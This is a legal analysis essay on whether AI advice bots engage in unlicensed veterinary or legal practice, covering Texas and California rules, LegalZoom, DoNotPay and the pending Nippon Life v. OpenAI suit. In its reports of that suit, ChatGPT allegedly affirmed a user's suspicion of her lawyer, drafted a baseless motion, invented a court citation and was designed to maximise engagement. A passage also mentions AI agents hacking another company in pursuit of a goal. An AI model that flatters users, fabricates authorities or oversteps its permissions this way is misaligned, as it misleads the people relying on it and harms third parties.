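
Hines had dropped his challenge to the rule as a whole, so the court decided only whether Texas could apply it to him. Commentators disagreed about what the ruling meant. In a letter to the trade magazine *Today's Veterinary Business*, Faeh described it as a limited exception for Hines's emails that left the Texas statute in full effect. In a separate exchange with Ferrill in the same magazine, Mark Cushing mocked the losing side for trying to minimize "a smashing defeat".

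Faeh is right about the order, but the reasoning is harder to limit. Another Texas veterinarian who only gave advice could make the same argument, and the state would need better evidence to defeat it. A veterinarian who prescribed drugs would find it harder to rely on the case.

An unlicensed adviser is in a different position from Hines, who had a license. The Texas Administrative Code's *Telemedicine* rule requires both a license and a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) to practice veterinary medicine remotely. Hines challenged only the VCPR requirement, and the Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Texas may require the license.

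An AI company could use part of Willett's opinion to argue that if telling an owner how to splint a bird's leg is speech when Hines does it by email, the same words are speech when they come from its product. But the first of Hines's milder rules relied on a veterinarian's professional judgment about when to withhold advice, and the evidence about his emails covered one veterinarian with decades of experience. Texas could argue that the animals' safety depends on veterinary training, and offer examples of bad advice from bots as evidence. The Supreme Court's later ruling in *Chiles v. Salazar*, about a licensed therapist's speech, also bears on how strong that defense must be.

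### What binds a pet-advice bot?

Texas defines veterinary practice to include diagnosing, treating or preventing an animal's disease, and using a title to suggest that one is qualified to do so. Individualized advice from a bot fits this definition fairly well. But a bot cannot comply with the rule requiring a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR), even with a camera, perfect records and round-the-clock availability, because the relationship requires a veterinarian who has taken responsibility for the animal.

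AAVSB's *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025) takes the position that chatbots may answer routine questions but "must not provide a diagnosis or treatment plan". The boards' association expects the risk to grow as owners rely on the internet for medical advice, but concedes that a board's power to stop the practice is "significantly limited" without federal oversight. The paper cites no case of a board acting against an AI product. It suggests only that boards might consider whether their bans on unlicensed practice, or on helping someone else practice without a license, apply to AI developers.

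Most of the paper is for veterinarians. AAVSB compares AI to a scalpel, since a practice act regulates how a veterinarian uses a scalpel but not the scalpel itself. AAVSB rates AI analysis of X-rays as medium risk if a veterinarian reviews the results. If nobody does, the rating is high risk, with a possible charge of unlicensed practice. It gives the same high rating to an AI-generated list of diagnoses and treatment plan that no veterinarian has checked. AAVSB wants veterinarians to get written consent each time AI plays any part in a decision about a patient, and to offer an alternative that uses only human judgment.

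A clinic that uses AI carefully should follow a long list of precautions, while a company with no veterinarian faces only one prohibition, which boards may struggle to enforce.

Federal oversight is also weaker than in human medicine. The FDA can act against an animal device after it reaches the market, but it cannot require a review beforehand. There is no established place to report errors by veterinary AI. AAVSB gives the example of a system trained on too few breeds, which might mistake the normal shape of an English bulldog's skull for several diseases.

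If licensing boards do not act against a bad pet-advice bot, quite possibly nobody will, because private lawsuits are unlikely. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2013 that pets are property and that their owners cannot recover damages for lost companionship. Willett, then a judge on that court, wrote the opinion. An owner whose dog died after bad advice might recover little more than the dog's value and some bills, and few lawyers would take such a case.

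### California rewrites its rules

A 2023 California law let veterinarians form a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) by live video. Previously, they had to perform a hands-on examination (California Veterinary Medical Board, 2023). The relationship was still specific to each condition, so a veterinarian who had examined a dog's infected ear needed another examination before treating its new limp.

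In January 2026, two members of the board's advisory committee recommended that a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) cover the whole animal and expire after a year, or after six months if the veterinarian examined the animal only by video (Sullivan and Ussery, 2026, *Legislative Proposal to Amend Business and Professions Code*). They also wanted to fix an unintended effect of the 2023 law. They said the law had required a VCPR for every veterinary service and let only veterinarians provide electronic services, which cut off help that other veterinary staff could have given.

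The proposal became Assembly Bill 1999, which the board co-sponsored. The governor signed it on September 14, 2026, and CalMatters' *AB 1999* (2026) lists it as Chapter 205 of that year's statutes. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

The 2023 law allowed only a person with a California license to treat animals in the state remotely, a restriction that matters a good deal for bots. Sullivan and Ussery would have deleted it as unnecessary, since the general licensing requirement would remain. The legislature put it back on June 17, according to Sotelo (2026), in *Update, Discussion, and Possible Action on 2025-2026 Legislation Impacting the Board*. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1999* (2026), defines telemedicine as practicing veterinary medicine through electronic technology, which includes live chat and text messages. The drafters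 seem to have had veterinarians and their staff in mind, but the definition also describes how a chatbot usually works. A company whose bot diagnosed Californian dogs would have to argue that the bot was not practicing veterinary medicine.

### A vomiting dog

Suppose that in 2027 a man in Sacramento asks an advice bot what to do about his three-year-old Labrador, which has vomited four times since last night.

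The bot starts with triage. It tells him that a dog that has a swollen belly or retches without vomiting needs an emergency clinic immediately, and it gives him the address of the nearest one. This is general advice and probably lawful, and a board would seem to have little reason to stop it. If the bot went further, California's new "teletriage" exception would not help the company much, because it lets a *veterinarian* diagnose and treat an emergency remotely without a VCPR until someone can see the animal.

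He then mentions that a corn cob is missing from the trash. If the bot lists the common causes of vomiting, including swallowed objects, its answer resembles Hines's email about the itchy dog. If it says that this Labrador probably has a blocked intestine, the answer is closer to the email about the pigeon, and a state could call it a diagnosis. The vaguer reply is therefore legally safer, even though the specific one is more likely to get the dog to a surgeon in time.

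Next he asks about famotidine, a human antacid he has in the bathroom. The bot uses the dog's weight to calculate a dose of half a tablet. This is individualized treatment advice, and the drug is extralabel for a dog, so a veterinarian who ordered it would need the in-person relationship that federal law requires. California exempts people who treat their own animals from its practice act, so any licensing case would be against the company, not him. The new law excludes surgical and dental operations from that exemption. Even if the dose is correct, the advice could be terrible, because waiting a day for an antacid to work could kill a dog with a blockage. A veterinarian who felt the dog's abdomen might have noticed the problem, which is the best argument for the examination rule that Texas defended so badly.

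Finally, the owner wants a prescription drug to stop the vomiting, and for this the bot needs a veterinarian. The company could have the bot take the Labrador's history and pass it to a California-licensed veterinarian, who could examine the dog by live video, get the owner's consent to telemedicine and prescribe. The veterinarian could prescribe an antibiotic this way for at most 14 days, and a controlled drug would require an in-person examination or a site visit. A questionnaire alone cannot create a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) for the dog, although it can be enough for a human patient in California.

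## Legal software before chatbots: form programs, LegalZoom and DoNotPay

Unlike Christian Hageseth and Ronald Hines, the companies that sold the first popular legal software did not hold professional licenses. From the late 1990s, courts had to decide whether a program that produces a will or a bankruptcy petition amounts to practicing law. Their answers varied by state and depended mostly on how much of the customer's work the software took over and what the seller had promised.

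### From courtrooms to corporations

Some American states once set few limits on who could practice law. New Hampshire opened the profession to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution opened it to every voter (Kalish 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). Other states were stricter and worried mainly about unqualified people representing others in court. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court thought the licensing law protected litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders".

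By the late 1800s, much legal work took place outside court, and corporations had begun to do it without lawyers. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917. Lawyers also used the rules on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) against real estate agents, bankers and insurance adjusters, according to a letter from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust and consumer protection law. The two agencies urged several states to reject such restrictions.

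Of 144 reported cases on the unauthorized practice of law between 1908 and 1969, only twelve involved actual injury, according to Fischer in *Policing the Self-Help Legal Market*. Most began with the bar's own investigations. The other 132 cases weren't necessarily harmless, since a customer may never learn that a document was defective. But the small number of injuries suggests that injured customers weren't driving enforcement, which raises the question of whom the rules protect.

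### Who enforces the rules, and what courts look for

In Texas, the state supreme court appoints a committee to enforce the statute against the unauthorized practice of law. In 1999 the committee had six lawyers and three lay members, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. In California, the State Bar investigates complaints. Missouri also lets customers sue an unlicensed provider for three times what they paid.

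Courts often insist on defining the practice of law themselves. Missouri's supreme court has held that the legislature may only assist the courts by setting penalties. Judges have not produced a complete definition, but they rely on a few recurring tests.

One test for legal practice is whether somebody applied the law to a particular person's facts. Another is whether they decided what type of document a customer needs, which a California court held in 1943 to be legal practice. Typing what the customer dictates is clerical work.

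Courts also ask whether the customer relied on the provider. Marilyn Brumbaugh sold secretarial services and divorce forms in Florida and never claimed to be a lawyer. The state's supreme court held in 1978 that she had practiced law anyway, because her customers relied on her to prepare their papers properly. The court allowed her to sell forms and type up what customers had written, but not to correct their mistakes.

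A chatbot that reads a tenant's lease, decides she needs a demand letter, and drafts one would do badly on all of these tests.

### Texas bans a program, then changes the law

Quicken Family Lawyer, sold by Parsons Technology, offered more than 100 legal forms with instructions. It asked users questions to work out which estate planning and health care documents suited them, and promised to tailor the documents to their situation. The label said that "expert attorneys" had developed and reviewed the product.

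In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas, Barefoot Sanders, held that selling the program in Texas was the unauthorized practice of law, and then banned its sale. Texas courts had already treated even a printed manual for writing one's own will as unauthorized practice, while New York had allowed Norman Dacey's probate book.

Sanders held that the program, "taken as a whole", went beyond a form book with instructions. Fischer recounts that Sanders thought the sales language made users more likely to rely on the documents. Parsons included a disclaimer saying that the program could not decide which forms were best for the user. But the disclaimer was not on the packaging, and after the first use a customer had to find it in the Help menu.

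Sanders told Parsons to go to the legislature if it disliked the ruling, and it did. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999), an analysis prepared for Texas legislators, summarizes the arguments for and against an exemption. Supporters said that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help legal materials, while complaints about lawyers were common. Opponents replied that people harmed by a program can't turn to the courts or the State Bar, as people harmed by a lawyer can.

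The exemption passed, and under Texas law, creating or selling software now does not count as practicing law if the product states clearly and conspicuously that it is "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". In *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), decided on June 29, the Fifth Circuit threw out the ban because of the new law, without deciding whether Sanders had read the old one correctly.

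This exemption might cover a chatbot. It extends to websites, as LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition* shows, and opponents of the bill had warned legislators about "cyber lawyers", interactive videos that could question a user and give a legal opinion on the answers. A company could argue that the legislature heard this objection and passed the bill anyway. Texas could reply that a few scripted videos are very different from a system that will discuss any legal problem at any length, although the statute does not mention that difference.

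### Bankruptcy software that chose the exemptions

In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days' access to a bankruptcy website called the Ziinet Engine. The site described its software as an expert system that "knows the law". He typed in his debts, income and property, and the software produced a complete set of forms.

The software also chose which property Reynoso would claim as exempt. Exemptions let a bankrupt person keep certain belongings from creditors, so someone who chooses badly can lose a car. Reynoso's form cited a section of the California code that he had not typed in, and a court found that he had not chosen the exemptions. The software wrote a statement for him, under penalty of perjury, that he had prepared the bankruptcy himself and had received no legal advice.

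The official handling Reynoso's bankruptcy noticed errors in the forms and learned about the website. Another official, the United States Trustee, then took the website's operator, Frankfort Digital Services, to bankruptcy court. Frankfort's owner was not a lawyer. The court imposed fines, banned Frankfort from preparing petitions in Northern California and ordered it to refund its customers there.

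Frankfort argued on appeal that it had only sold software, which the customer used to prepare his own forms. The Ninth Circuit's *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) rejected this argument because the program restated the customer's answers and determined where they belonged, rather than just putting his words into boxes.

That made Frankfort a "bankruptcy petition preparer" under federal law, a non-lawyer who prepares filings for pay and is allowed to do little more than type them. Applying California law, the court held that Frankfort had also practiced law, because it advertised legal expertise and its software selected the schedules and exemptions. The court called the result "personalized — albeit automated — counsel".

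*Reynoso* is the most useful early case for a state that wants to act against an advice bot, because the court did not require a human adviser. But the judges relied on several features together, including Frankfort's boasts and a collection of supposed bankruptcy loopholes, and in a footnote they declined to say whether software alone could practice law. A company that avoided such boasts would have a better case than Frankfort did, but it would be reasonably safe only if its program also stopped choosing exemptions.

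### LegalZoom's forms and LegalZoom's service

LegalZoom's online customers could buy a blank form to download and complete themselves, or answer a questionnaire and receive a finished document. Todd Janson of Missouri paid $121.95 for a will produced from the questionnaire. He and two men who had bought company formation papers sued LegalZoom on behalf of other Missouri customers. They did not argue that any document was defective, and they had never believed they were getting legal advice.

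The process was largely automatic:

1. The customer answered questions, and the software skipped those that earlier answers had made irrelevant. Somebody without children saw no questions about children.
2. An employee checked the answers for spelling, completeness and consistency, and contacted the customer about any factual error.
3. The software put the answers into a template written by lawyers from outside Missouri, and removed the parts that did not apply.
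4. An employee checked the layout, printed the document and mailed it. The customer had not seen it before then.

The questionnaire sometimes steered customers toward an answer. For example, it asked whether they wanted to protect the will's executor from liability, and then showed that most people answered "yes".

In *Janson v. LegalZoom.com, Inc.* (2011), Judge Nanette Laughrey of the federal district court for the Western District of Missouri distinguished LegalZoom's blank forms from its questionnaire. She thought the forms were similar to the do-it-yourself divorce kits that Missouri had allowed since 1978. Buyers of a kit choose the provisions themselves and know that they must get them right. The questionnaire, however, was a service that prepared the document for the customer. LegalZoom had made this hard to deny by advertising that after a few questions, "LegalZoom takes over".

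Laughrey's reasoning is less convincing. She wrote that the service went beyond self-help "because of the role played by its human employees", but those employees mostly checked spelling and page breaks. By this logic, LegalZoom could have improved its legal position by eliminating those checks, which would have made the documents worse.

Her second reason points the other way. A LegalZoom employee had used Missouri law to build the questionnaire, so a person had supplied the legal judgment in advance. That reasoning would cover a fully automatic form program, but it fits a language model less well, because the model learns patterns from a huge amount of text and nobody at the developer writes out the rules for a Missouri will. A developer could say that none of its employees selected the law for the customer, though a court might reasonably answer that the company still sold the result.

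Laughrey also rejected LegalZoom's free speech defense, reasoning that Missouri was regulating conduct rather than speech. That reasoning is weaker now, since the Supreme Court gave professional speech more protection in 2018. However, she ruled for LegalZoom on patent and trademark applications, because federal law governs who may file them.

The court refused to decide the rest of the case in LegalZoom's favor before trial, but it did not find that the company had broken the law. The two sides soon agreed in principle to settle, according to Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis*. Although the criminal fine in Missouri was at most $100, LegalZoom had good reason to settle, because triple damages on Janson's will alone would have been $365.85 and the class covered customers going back to 2004.

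LegalZoom sued the North Carolina State Bar after the bar sent it cease-and-desist letters, as *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019) describes.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay went much further in its advertising, calling itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and saying it could sue anyone at the press of a button. At one time it charged $36 every two months. Its features covered parking tickets, demand letters, divorce agreements and small claims cases.

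In November 2021, the State Bar of California opened an investigation into whether DoNotPay was engaged in the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). Two months later, DoNotPay's chief executive promised to drop the "robot lawyer" slogan, but the company kept using it. The bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023. DoNotPay replied the same day that it had removed from its website the slogan and every product that generated legal documents. Its advertising still used the slogan as late as November 2023.

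In January 2023, DoNotPay's founder, Joshua Browder, announced the company's most ambitious plan, in which a defendant in traffic court would wear an earpiece and repeat responses generated by the software. Browder abandoned the plan that month, saying that state bar officials had threatened him and that one had raised the possibility of jail. The threats were enough to stop the plan, though no court had ruled on whether it was illegal.

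DoNotPay then faced private lawsuits. Jonathan Faridian, a customer in California, filed a proposed class action in March 2023, alleging that the company had provided poor documents and had no law license. MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued DoNotPay as a competitor. A federal judge dismissed that case in November 2023 because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had injured it, for instance by taking its clients.

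According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, a customer who wanted to sue over an assault had to describe it in a "short phrase". The chatbot then invited further questions but answered all of them with the same irrelevant message about account settings. The customer received a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning.

DoNotPay had not tested the quality of most of its legal features or hired lawyers to do so. Its website attributed a flattering quotation to the *Los Angeles Times*, but a high school student had written it for a section of the paper's site open to young people's contributions.

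### Why the FTC did not mention a missing license in its charges

The FTC charged DoNotPay with making false or unsupported claims, and its complaint mentions California's investigation only as background. This is mainly because the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws.

The approach also made the case easier to prove, because the agency only had to compare the advertising with the product. It did not need to decide whether a demand letter is legal work, or whether the company or the customer had written it. And a UPL charge would have been awkward for an agency that had spent years urging states to narrow their UPL rules.

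The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* has an issue date of January 14, 2025. The FTC (2025) gives January 16 as the date of the commissioners' 5–0 vote, and the agency announced the result on February 11. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the charges. It had to:

- pay $193,000, about what 900 subscribers would have paid in a year at $36 every two months;
- stop claiming that its service works like a human lawyer unless it has reliable evidence for the claim;
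- email customers who had first subscribed between 2021 and 2023 to tell them about the settlement.

The order lasts at least twenty years and requires DoNotPay to have evidence before it claims to perform any professional service as a professional would, including legal, medical and veterinary services.

But the order regulates DoNotPay's claims about its product and places few limits on the product itself. DoNotPay may still sell legal letters, even bad ones, if it describes them accurately. During the public comment period, one advocacy group asked for audits and another asked for clear warnings about errors. The FTC declined both requests because it thought the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient, according to its replies in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025).

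Licensing bars an unlicensed company however good its service is, whereas the FTC's order would let DoNotPay advertise its legal service as excellent as soon as it had the evidence. A seller that made no claims about quality could avoid this kind of case without doing any testing, although a customer might reasonably assume that somebody had checked the documents.

### People who would otherwise have no lawyer

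The best argument for legal software is that most people who use it were never going to hire a lawyer. Roughly three-quarters of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in a year, such as a debt, an eviction or a dispute over benefits. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them.

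Many people without lawyers now use AI. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in more than 18 percent of court filings by self-represented litigants. Programs that use trained volunteers face similar licensing obstacles, which the nonprofit Upsolve challenged in *Upsolve v. James*.

Some lawyers have come to accept part of this argument. The New York County Lawyers Association (NYCLA) once tried to stop Dacey's book, but its task force on online legal documents later concluded that accurate, modestly priced forms can benefit people with low and moderate incomes. The task force still wanted some regulation, because many providers lacked basic protections for customers and their data.

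There is decent evidence that people make mistakes without help. Fischer describes a 1993 study of fill-in-the-blank wills that four states had approved. Fewer than 30 percent of participants completed the forms without error, and nearly a quarter of the wills were partly invalid. This also weakens the claim that a lack of complaints shows self-help products are safe, because by the time a will fails, the customer has died and can't complain.

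The study does not compare these people with similar people who had no will, which for many would be the realistic alternative. It also does not support the distinction in *Janson*, because the participants had filled in blank forms, the product that Missouri allows. A program that asks questions, detects missing answers and corrects obvious mistakes could prevent some of their errors, but it would also look more like unauthorized practice.

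## Nippon Life v. OpenAI: is ChatGPT practicing law?

DoNotPay settled with the FTC before any court had decided whether its software practiced law. A federal judge in Chicago now faces that question about ChatGPT, a far more widely used product. In its March 4 complaint, Nippon Life (2026), the American subsidiary of a Japanese insurer, accuses OpenAI of practicing law in Illinois through ChatGPT. The company wants OpenAI to pay over the use of ChatGPT by Graciela Dela Torre, its legal opponent. Dela Torre is not a plaintiff, and she has described ChatGPT in court papers as a tool designed for people like her.

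### How a settled claim came back to court

Most of what follows is the insurer's account, which no court has tested. Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had a group disability policy with Nippon Life. In 2019 she filed a claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled under the policy. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled on January 2, 2024. In return for a payment, she gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to a dismissal "with prejudice", which meant she could not sue over them again.

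On January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied four days later that the release made this impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

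According to the complaint, ChatGPT answered by proposing a motion under Rule 60(b) of the federal civil procedure rules, which lets a court set aside a final judgment on a few grounds. It suggested arguing, among other things, that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. It put this argument under the rule's provision on fraud and misconduct, but the argument did not fit because that provision covers misconduct by the *opposing* party. ChatGPT then drafted the motion, and she filed it on January 22 (docket entry 37). The judge denied it on February 13 (entry 94), writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

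By then Dela Torre had started a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it. One of her filings cited a South Carolina decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that does not exist. When asked about the case, ChatGPT described the same decision with the same citation. Unless it had found her filing online, that is fairly good evidence that she got the citation from ChatGPT.

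Accounts of the case differ on how many documents she filed, mostly because they count different things. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* and Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* list 21 motions, eight notices and statements, and one subpoena, all from the first lawsuit. *ChatGPT on trial* (Curtis-Ives, 2026) counts 74 documents, apparently by adding the 44 motions, demands and similar papers from the second. The complaint also lists 14 requests for the court to take notice of supposed facts, but one of these requests is already included in the 44, so the total is 87. Kalish gives "over 60 filings and a subpoena".

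Some of these papers were plainly improper if the complaint describes them accurately. The subpoena demanded surveillance records within five days in a case that had been over for a year. The insurer's in-house lawyer, Justin Wax Jacobs, whose name is now on the complaint against OpenAI, got extra time because of an accident. She then asked the court to make him prove his injuries, and later accused him of forgery.

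### Two claims that depend on intent

Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the licensing law, order OpenAI to stop helping Dela Torre, and permanently ban it from practicing law in Illinois.

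To win on interference, the insurer must show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced her to break it. The dates in the complaint make inducement hard to prove, because she told Probst that she wanted to reopen the case before she showed ChatGPT his reply. The insurer also argues at length that anger and a desire for revenge drove her filings, which it needs to show for its abuse-of-process claim. She could have been angry and also encouraged by ChatGPT, but stronger evidence of her anger weakens the claim that ChatGPT induced her. The insurer's better allegation is that a layperson with hand problems could not have filed so much without ChatGPT.

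OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to Kalish, it argued that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" because the model predicts a suitable sequence of words. Nippon Life replied that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, as shown by how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. But a company can check millions of chats automatically without any employee reading the ones at issue.

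The two sides have also argued about whether software can intend anything. Nippon Life cited legal scholars who think that AI agents show behavior the law associates with intent, such as persisting and adapting without human correction. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have "desired" the outcome. Nippon Life then pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked into another company. OpenAI's own report on the incident called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. That report undermines the description of the software as a mere word predictor, but it proves much less about a chatbot that answered one woman's questions in January 2025.

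Knowledge and bad intent matter less to the licensing claim because the Illinois ban, as the complaint quotes it, doesn't require either. A nonlawyer who drafts a neighbor's lawsuit out of kindness still violates the ban.

### What the licensing claim has to establish

The argument that OpenAI practiced law without a license has four premises, and Nippon Life needs all of them:

1. The Illinois statute applies to OpenAI.
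2. The help that ChatGPT gave Dela Torre was legal practice.
3. Giving that help was OpenAI's act, rather than only hers.
4. An opponent in court may sue over it.

Illinois has two laws against the unauthorized practice of law. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, provides that "no person" may practice law without a license from the state's supreme court. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 act the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon Life did not plead it.

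This omission gives OpenAI an argument it would otherwise hardly have. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the line "ChatGPT is not a person" from the company's motion. That would be irrelevant under the 1917 law, but under the Attorney Act the insurer has to answer that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and then persuade the judge that "person" includes a company. Curtis-Ives regards this as the core legal question in the case.

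Both sides have decent arguments. The Attorney Act refers to a person holding "himself or herself" out as a provider of legal services, which sounds like a human being. OpenAI could add that Illinois would not have needed a separate law for corporations if the older act already covered them. But the act covers providing legal services "directly or indirectly", and selling access to software that drafts motions could be providing them indirectly. Nippon Life also relies on a definition of legal practice from a 1933 case against an association of taxpayers, not an individual.

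The choice of statute also limits what the case can settle. If the judge rules only that "person" in the Attorney Act does not include OpenAI, the court will not have decided whether a chatbot's advice is legal practice, and the next plaintiff can try suing under the 1917 law. Nippon Life could also ask to amend its complaint.

The insurer has a stronger argument that ChatGPT's alleged work was legal practice. The Illinois Supreme Court's definition of legal practice includes preparing pleadings and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. ChatGPT allegedly read a lawyer's letter, chose a procedural rule, applied it to Dela Torre's facts and wrote the motion. That is at least as much as the bankruptcy software in *Reynoso* did when it chose its customers' exemptions.

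OpenAI replied, as RTÉ reports it, that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". This is an odd defense to a charge of unlicensed practice, because a human defendant who claimed to know nothing about the law would strengthen the case against them. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the motion, where OpenAI praises ChatGPT as a "research aid that advances access to justice". Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting the benefit of both positions. According to the complaint, ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar exam, a passing score.

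A more promising reply is that Dela Torre was not OpenAI's client, since she did not hire it to represent her and she signed and filed the papers herself. But the lack of a formal engagement did not protect the lawyer in *Togstad* from liability, and it might not protect an unlicensed adviser either.

OpenAI told the court that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool for doing so. It said the quality of her arguments was a matter for her and the judge in her case. OpenAI's users also agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's position as arguing that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT.

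The right to represent oneself is well established, but it covers only the litigant. Kalish points out that if a friend without a license had given Dela Torre the same help, the friend would have no exemption and the case would be clear-cut. OpenAI therefore needs ChatGPT to resemble a law library more than a friend. ChatGPT differs from a library in that it can read a letter and tell its owner that her lawyer is manipulating her. It also differs from a friend, because it produces a different motion for everyone who asks, and no human decides what each one should contain.

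Nippon Life responds that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool under ordinary product liability law. That law can make a company pay for a defective product, but it does not mean the company *performed* whatever the customer did with it. A firm that sells a faulty scalpel may owe damages to an injured patient without having practiced surgery. The insurer's stronger argument is that OpenAI stays involved after the sale. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its servers, decides which requests it refuses, and can change its answers at any time.

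The weakest premise may be that an opponent in a lawsuit can sue over unlicensed practice. The passage of the Attorney Act that the complaint quotes makes unlicensed practice a contempt of court but does not mention damages for the other side. Even Missouri's triple damages are for an unlicensed provider's customers, not for those customers' opponents. The complaint also relies on federal courts' inherent power to discipline nonlawyers who practice before them, but a judge can use that power without awarding $10 million in damages.

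Nippon Life at least has an injury it can measure, unlike the law firm that sued DoNotPay. OpenAI replied that the insurer's "apparent frustration with having to defend a pro se lawsuit" is no basis for liability ("pro se" means without a lawyer). A company facing a nuisance litigant can already ask the judge for sanctions or limits on further filings. Those remedies work slowly, judging by the 87 filings, and they apply to Dela Torre rather than OpenAI.

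The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

### Would a license have been the right fix?

On Nippon Life's theory, good legal advice from ChatGPT would have been just as unlawful as the advice Dela Torre got. Suppose ChatGPT had told her that Probst was right, that her release barred the claim, and that a motion to reopen would almost certainly fail. This would have saved Nippon Life most of its $300,000, but it would still have been individualized legal advice.

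Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues for this reason that the case is really about product liability. In its view, the underlying failure was ChatGPT's design more than the invented citation. A design claim could target the way the chatbot validated a user's suspicion of her lawyer and then kept producing paperwork. The complaint begins to make such a claim by alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users engaged. But product liability usually covers physical injury and property damage, not an insurer's legal bills. That limit is less of a problem for the patients who have sued OpenAI over medical advice.

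The ban Nippon Life wants would be very broad. If "all advice" in legal matters counts as practicing law, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from telling a tenant in Chicago whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The order about Dela Torre would be much narrower, and probably useless, because she could switch to another company's chatbot.

### The October 2025 usage policy

On October 29, 2025, after most of the events in the complaint, OpenAI revised its usage policies. The new version prohibits using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a license, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*.

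Nippon Life treats the revision as an admission. It alleges that the earlier terms contained no such prohibition, and that OpenAI knew people were using ChatGPT for legal work but didn't add one until the damage was done. Federal evidence rules generally bar a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove earlier fault, but they sometimes allow it for other purposes, such as showing that the precaution was feasible.

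OpenAI can use the same words as a defense, since a user who gets tailored legal advice against the rules looks more like the responsible party. The strength of that defense depends on what the rule forbids. Curtis-Ives reads it as a ban on *obtaining* tailored advice, while the complaint describes a ban on using ChatGPT to *provide* it. On the second reading, the policy mainly targets someone who builds a legal advice service on OpenAI's models. A woman asking about her own lawsuit isn't providing advice to anyone, so she would not have broken that rule even if it had existed in January 2025.

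The policy does not seem to have changed what ChatGPT does. When reports spread that it would no longer discuss law or medicine, Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health AI, publicly denied them, saying that the wording was not a new change to the terms and that the model's behavior had not changed. The complaint, filed four months after the revision, alleges that ChatGPT still provides legal services "to any user who requests them". If both Singhal and the complaint are right, ChatGPT kept doing on request what OpenAI's terms prohibited. That would weaken the company's argument that misuse is the user's responsibility, because OpenAI is far better placed than its users to enforce the rule.

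### More people in court without lawyers

Dela Torre is an extreme case of something that has become common. Two 2026 studies of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, found that the share with a self-represented party rose to about 17 percent after many years at about 11 percent. Neither study can prove that AI caused the rise, but both looked for signs of AI use in the complaints.

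*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, in civil rights cases and miscellaneous claims under federal statutes. It scored each complaint on three features associated with AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so the useful number is the increase over that baseline, which was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points among those written on a court's form.

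Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on a random sample of 200 complaints a year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so the 18 percent is not the rate for self-represented people, although Kalish reports "over 18 percent" as their rate. Their true rate could well be higher, because the archive that supplied the sample underrepresents their cases.

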